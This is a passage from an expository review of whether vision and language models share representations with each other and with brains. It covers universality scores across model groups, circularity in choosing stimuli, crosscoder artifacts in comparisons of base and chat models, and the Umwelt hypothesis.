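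Even for that researcher, agreement between two individuals seems better understood as a minimum than as a perfect score. A model that scores clearly below another brain, with the same map and enough data, probably lacks something that brains share. But it could match the other brain's score and still lack half of the shared signal, as in the example. Feather and colleagues describe the agreement they can measure as a lower bound on the true value, and also call it a minimum that models should reach.

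Taken literally, their test can fail a perfect model of what people share for being too close to everyone. When people have stable differences, such a model has a correlation of 0.71 with each person, while people have a correlation of 0.50 with each other. Its distances to people don't come from the same distribution as the distances between people, so with enough people it would fail. In practice, researchers count being this close as a pass, as Chung and colleagues did. Feather and colleagues recognize that a model may come to resemble an "average" brain, much as the average of many guesses can beat most individual guesses.

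They also describe a stricter test for models meant to explain why individuals vary. Researchers would train several copies of the model, for example from different random starts, and check that the copies differ from one another as much as animals do. A single model of the average brain could not pass this test, even if it predicted each individual well.

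## Can a consensus of many models replace a single reference?

Every network and every brain has peculiarities, and researchers who compare models with only one of them can mistake its peculiarities for a standard. Some researchers therefore use a large group of networks as the reference and look for features that recur across it. Two studies of vision models have found recurring features this way and shown that they match primate brains better than other features do. But researchers still have to choose the group, and that choice can determine which features count as universal.

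### Finding what many networks share

The method begins with many networks that process the same images. Researchers break each network's activations into dimensions, where a dimension gives every image one number, such as how strongly the image resembles food. They then score each dimension by how well the other networks reproduce it. Chen and Bonner define the universality of a dimension d as

$$U(d)=\mathrm{median}\,(r_{d,1},\,r_{d,2},\,\dots,\,r_{d,m})$$

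Here r_{d,j} is the correlation between dimension d and a regression's prediction of it from network j, on images the regression has not seen. A dimension scores close to 1 if all the other networks contain it and close to 0 if none do.

This score directly measures what the models have in common, unlike a table of pairwise similarities. Suppose three models each contain a different two of three features. Each feature in a model is then present in only one of the other two models and scores 0.5, which shows that no feature is common to all three.

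The last step is to test whether the high-scoring dimensions also predict something outside the group of models, such as brain activity or human judgments.

### Shared dimensions and the human visual cortex

Chen and Bonner used the principal components of each network layer as its dimensions. They computed the components from 72,128 photographs and compared them on 872 others that eight people had viewed in a brain scanner. Before the analysis, they kept only each feature's strongest response in each image, so the results concern what an image contains and not where things appear in it.

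They also gave each dimension a brain similarity score. They used regression to predict the dimension from each person's visual cortex activity, correlated the prediction with the dimension's actual values, and averaged the correlations over the eight people. Because the regression runs from the brain to the network, a network can't score well just by containing a large mix of features. The table shows the rank correlations between the two scores across dimensions. The last column controls for each component's rank by variance.

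| Group of networks | Networks | Dimensions | Universality and brain similarity | Controlling for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, different random starts | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Different architectures | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Different training tasks | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions scored near zero on both universality and similarity to the brain. A small minority of dimensions in the trained networks were highly universal, and these were also by far the most similar to the brain. Very few dimensions matched the brain but were missing from most other networks. Such dimensions would be expected if brain-like features required a particular architecture or task.

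The untrained networks had the highest correlation in the table, so these correlations are not good evidence that training causes this agreement. Some dimensions may be easy to predict from any system that processes images. Better evidence is that the shared dimensions of untrained networks had much lower brain similarity than those of trained networks. Their content also differed. In the layer before the output, the 100 most universal dimensions of the networks trained on different tasks had an RSA score of 0.37 with a language model's representations of the images' captions. The score was 0.05 for untrained networks and 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions of the trained ones.

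In a further test, Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its ten or five most universal dimensions and compared it with the brain using RSA. The trained networks' scores rose slightly. This is partly expected, because universal dimensions usually have high variance and high-variance dimensions dominate RSA. Still, it shows that a network can get its usual RSA score even after losing nearly everything that distinguishes it from other networks.

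### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* used a stricter score on a much larger group. The researchers showed 162 models 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories. For each model they computed a matrix S of similarities among the photographs, using the layer before the output, and approximated it with 50 dimensions:

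$$S\approx WW^{\top},\qquad W\ge 0$$

Each column of W is a dimension, and each entry in the column is one photograph's value on that dimension. Because no value can be negative, a dimension can only add to the similarity between two photographs. This constraint tends to produce dimensions that people can describe, such as plants or round metal objects.

To compare two models, the researchers paired their dimensions one to one and took the squared cosine of each pair. They corrected these values for chance by shuffling the photographs, using the same kind of threshold that Gröger and colleagues used for CKA, and then averaged them over the other 161 models. One-to-one pairing is stricter than regression, which can match a dimension to a combination of many others.

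The universality scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from nearly 0 to 0.54. They averaged 0.196, compared with 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for raw pixels. Repeating the decomposition on a single model gave a median agreement of 0.84, which serves as a ceiling for the scores. Even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of that ceiling.

People then looked for a common property in the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found none for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones, which mostly grouped objects by meaning. However, a dimension's universality was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to its model's similarity matrix (correlation 0.01). Dimensions specific to one or a few models therefore make up a substantial part of each representation, even if people can't interpret them.

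The outside tests used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques and 4.6 million human judgments about which of three objects was least like the other two. Models with higher average universality predicted both better, with correlations of 0.74 for the recordings and 0.76 for the judgments. Comparisons within each model gave the same result. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of the human choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The more universal half also predicted the macaque recordings significantly better.

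Universality did not increase with a model's size or ImageNet accuracy. This counts against the idea that vision models converge as they become more capable, at least on this measure and among these models.

### What an outside test can rule out

It would be circular to define universal dimensions by agreement among models and then report that the models share them. The brain test partly avoids this problem because neither study used brain data to choose the dimensions. If the consensus reflected only quirks that the networks happened to share, we would have little reason to expect it to predict a monkey's neural activity.

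*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* repeated the analysis on 79 untrained networks. Their universality, measured against one another, was unrelated to how well they predicted the macaque recordings (correlation 0.06). It still predicted how well they matched human judgments (0.67), perhaps because properties of the images and the architectures shape both universality and the match to human judgments. The macaque recordings are therefore a more informative test here than the human judgments.

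A match could still come from different features that vary together in the photographs. A test on brains also can't reveal a feature that the brain represents but no network in the group does, because that feature won't be among the candidates.

### When related models outvote the rest

Suppose eight of ten models were trained to imitate the same parent model. All ten represent brightness. The eight related models also represent texture, and the two unrelated models represent shape. To score a feature in a model that has it, we give every other model a 1 if it has the feature too and a 0 if it doesn't. A second score counts the eight related models as one family and compares only across families.

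| Feature | Models that have it | Average over nine others | Median over nine others | Each family counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | All ten | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Texture | Eight related | 0.78 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape | Two unrelated | 0.11 | 0 | 0.5 |

Shape is better evidence of convergence than texture, because two models learned shape independently, while the eight models that share texture inherited it from one parent. Only the last column shows this. With the median, texture looks as universal as brightness, and shape looks like a chance feature of two models.

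The untrained networks show how much the group matters. Their dimensions had an average universality of 0.047 when scored against trained models, but 0.223 when scored against other untrained networks. That is higher than the 0.196 for trained models, so a study of untrained networks alone would find plenty of universal dimensions. Chen and Bonner make the same point with an imaginary group of networks trained to count red pixels. The count would be universal within the group but useless for predicting other networks or brains.

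Drawing random subsets of the models does not test for this problem, because a random subset has roughly the same mix of models as the full group. In the example above, texture would usually still determine the consensus. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reports that the ranking of models hardly changed when the researchers used a random fifth of the group (correlation 0.97). Leaving out all models with a similar architecture is a better check, and the correlation was then 0.83. Even this leaves other shared influences, since 64 of the 162 models had learned the same ImageNet classification task.

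Training data seem to matter in some cases. The researchers scored four networks that differed only in their training images against the 162 models. The network trained on faces scored 0.056 and the one trained on ImageNet 0.106. In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner instead compared four networks from the same family with each other, and found that they still shared some dimensions and that these best matched the brain. The two results are compatible, because a network trained on faces may share a few general features with the other networks in its family but lack many of the object features common in the larger group.

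Researchers could reduce the problem by counting each family once, as in the table. They would have to do this separately for architecture, training data and objective, because a model can belong to a different family in each respect. A dimension that stays universal under all three groupings would be much stronger evidence of shared representations than one that depends on how the group was assembled. Changing the grouping tests a consensus in the same way that rotating the reference tests a comparison of single models.

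### Choosing stimuli on which models agree

A consensus also depends on the images or sentences used to find it. Suppose the models' true agreement score is 0.30 on every sentence, but the measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.10, depending on which models are in the group. The tenth of the sentences with the highest scores will average about 0.48. With a new group of models, the same sentences would average 0.30. Reporting 0.48 as the models' agreement would be circular, because the sentences were chosen for their high scores.

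In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024) selected stimuli by model agreement for a different purpose. For both language and vision, they chose one set of stimuli on which models agreed strongly and another on which models agreed weakly, then compared the models with human brains on each set. The models matched the brains better on the high-agreement stimuli, which the researchers took as evidence that models match brains because both have converged on the same representations.

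This design avoids the most obvious circularity because the models' responses determined the sets, and the brain responses could have shown no difference between them. The low-agreement set is an essential control because, with only the high-agreement set, a good match to the brain might have reflected just a good model or a clean recording.

The result does not show how well models match brains on ordinary stimuli, because both sets have extreme levels of agreement. The sets may also differ in other ways. For example, if the high-agreement sentences cover more distinct topics, they will differ more from one another, which will make it easier for any reasonable model to match brain activity. Researchers would have to equalize such properties, and the reliability of the brain responses, across the sets before attributing the whole difference in brain match to shared representations.

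### Training one dictionary on several models

Instead of finding dimensions in each model and then matching them, researchers can look for common features in several models at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes another network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list, or dictionary, of directions. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* cites a "universal" version by Thasarathan and colleagues that learns one dictionary for a small set of vision models. A crosscoder is a similar tool, often used to compare a language model before and after further training. For models A and B, it approximates the activations for input x as

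$$h^{A}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{A},\qquad h^{B}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{B}$$

leaving out constant terms. Entry j has a separate direction d in each model, but its activation f is the same for both. If one of the two directions has a length of zero, researchers usually conclude that only the other model has the feature.

The common activation can make different features look shared. Suppose again that model A represents only roundness and model B only redness, and that the two features have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images. A single entry that follows the average of roundness and redness explains 95% of the variance in each model. A dictionary that favors few active entries will tend to use this entry, which will then look like a feature that both models have.

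A shared dictionary can also hide common features, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The standard crosscoder keeps few entries active by adding a penalty for each entry:

$$f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

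The crosscoder's penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose an entry has an activation of 1 and the crosscoder minimizes the squared error plus 0.4 times the penalty. The best length for each direction is then the feature's true strength minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative. A feature with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets lengths of 0.8 and 0. The feature appears to be new in the chat model, although the base model has it too.

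The penalty also doesn't favor describing a common feature with one shared entry over two separate ones. If the feature has a strength of 1 in both models, a shared entry adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate entries, one for each model, also add 2. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with one entry labeled base-only and the other chat-only.

One test for these errors takes each entry that seemed to belong only to the chat model and calculates how much of it would best explain each model's activations. If the ratio of the base model's amount to the chat model's is near 0, the entry is specific to the chat model. If it is near 1, both models have it. The standard crosscoder produced 3,176 supposedly chat-only entries, and most were affected by one or both errors.

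A version called BatchTopK largely avoided the errors. It has no penalty on length and keeps only the entries that are most active across a batch of texts. Duplicate entries for one feature are therefore wasteful, because they take up two places instead of one. The chat-only entries it found were easier to interpret and helped explain differences between the two models' predictions.

The two crosscoders used the same models and the same number of active entries but gave very different pictures of what the models share. Minder and colleagues studied a model and its fine-tuned version, which likely share a lot. With unrelated models, limiting the number of active entries might encourage the opposite error, because merging features that merely occur together, like roundness and redness, uses fewer entries. Checking each entry against each model's own activations, as Minder and colleagues did,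 would help detect that too.

### A common world or common constraints?

Even a well-built consensus doesn't explain why the models agree. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems develop similar representations because they face similar constraints, not because there is one best way to represent the world. In biology, an *Umwelt* is the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, which suits its needs. For a network, the constraints include its architecture, training data and objective.

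Bosch and colleagues argue that the networks in consensus studies all have a human-centered Umwelt. The networks learn from photographs that people took of places where people live, and often from categories that people named. Networks that resemble each other and the human brain may therefore form only one of many possible clusters of similar systems. Bosch and colleagues suggest testing this with models of other senses and species, and with training data and objectives that differ more from those of humans.

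They also object to treating differences as noise. Species differ in ways that suit how they live, and experience with reading or cars changes how people's brains respond. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. We would not expect such systematic differences if they were only failures to reach a common ideal.

This is a strong argument against the view that all capable systems converge completely, but few people who study universal dimensions believe that. Chen and Bonner say their results allow for meaningful differences between networks, and Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be common to all animals. The disagreement is mostly about how much is shared and what causes it.

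The best evidence for universality is that the same dimensions appear in networks with different architectures and tasks, and also predict activity in brains that played no part in selecting them. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* adds further support. It found that universality rose in eight of nine models, from an average of 0.203 to 0.258, after other researchers trained them to match human similarity judgments. That training was not meant to make the models more like other models. A post on the forum LessWrong called Chen and Bonner's results "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will arrive at the same high-level concepts.

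That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a human-centered Umwelt would produce all of these results too. Training a model on human judgments makes its constraints more human, so both accounts predict that it will become more like other models built for human purposes. The finding that people can't interpret most model-specific dimensions is also ambiguous, because those dimensions may be noise or may be useful for something that people don't notice.

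Other evidence suggests that training for a particular purpose can undo a shared property. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* examined how variance is spread across dimensions and found the same mathematical pattern in most human visual areas, but not in some higher ones. Networks trained without labels also had the pattern, but lost it after further training on a specific task. The pattern describes the overall shape of a representation, but two systems with the same shape can encode different features.

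One question at CCN's *Community Event* (2025), a conference session for supporters and critics of universality, was what experiment could settle their dispute. The Umwelt account risks explaining any result, since researchers can nearly always find some constraint that two similar systems share. To test it, they would have to say in advance which constraints matter, then build groups of models that differ in them. For example, one group could learn from ordinary photographs and another from ultraviolet images, with a bee's resolution and tasks. If the same dimensions recurred in both groups and predicted human brain activity equally well, a human-centered Umwelt would be hard to defend as the explanation. If each group had its own consensus and only one matched people, the dimensions now called universal would be better described as human-centered.
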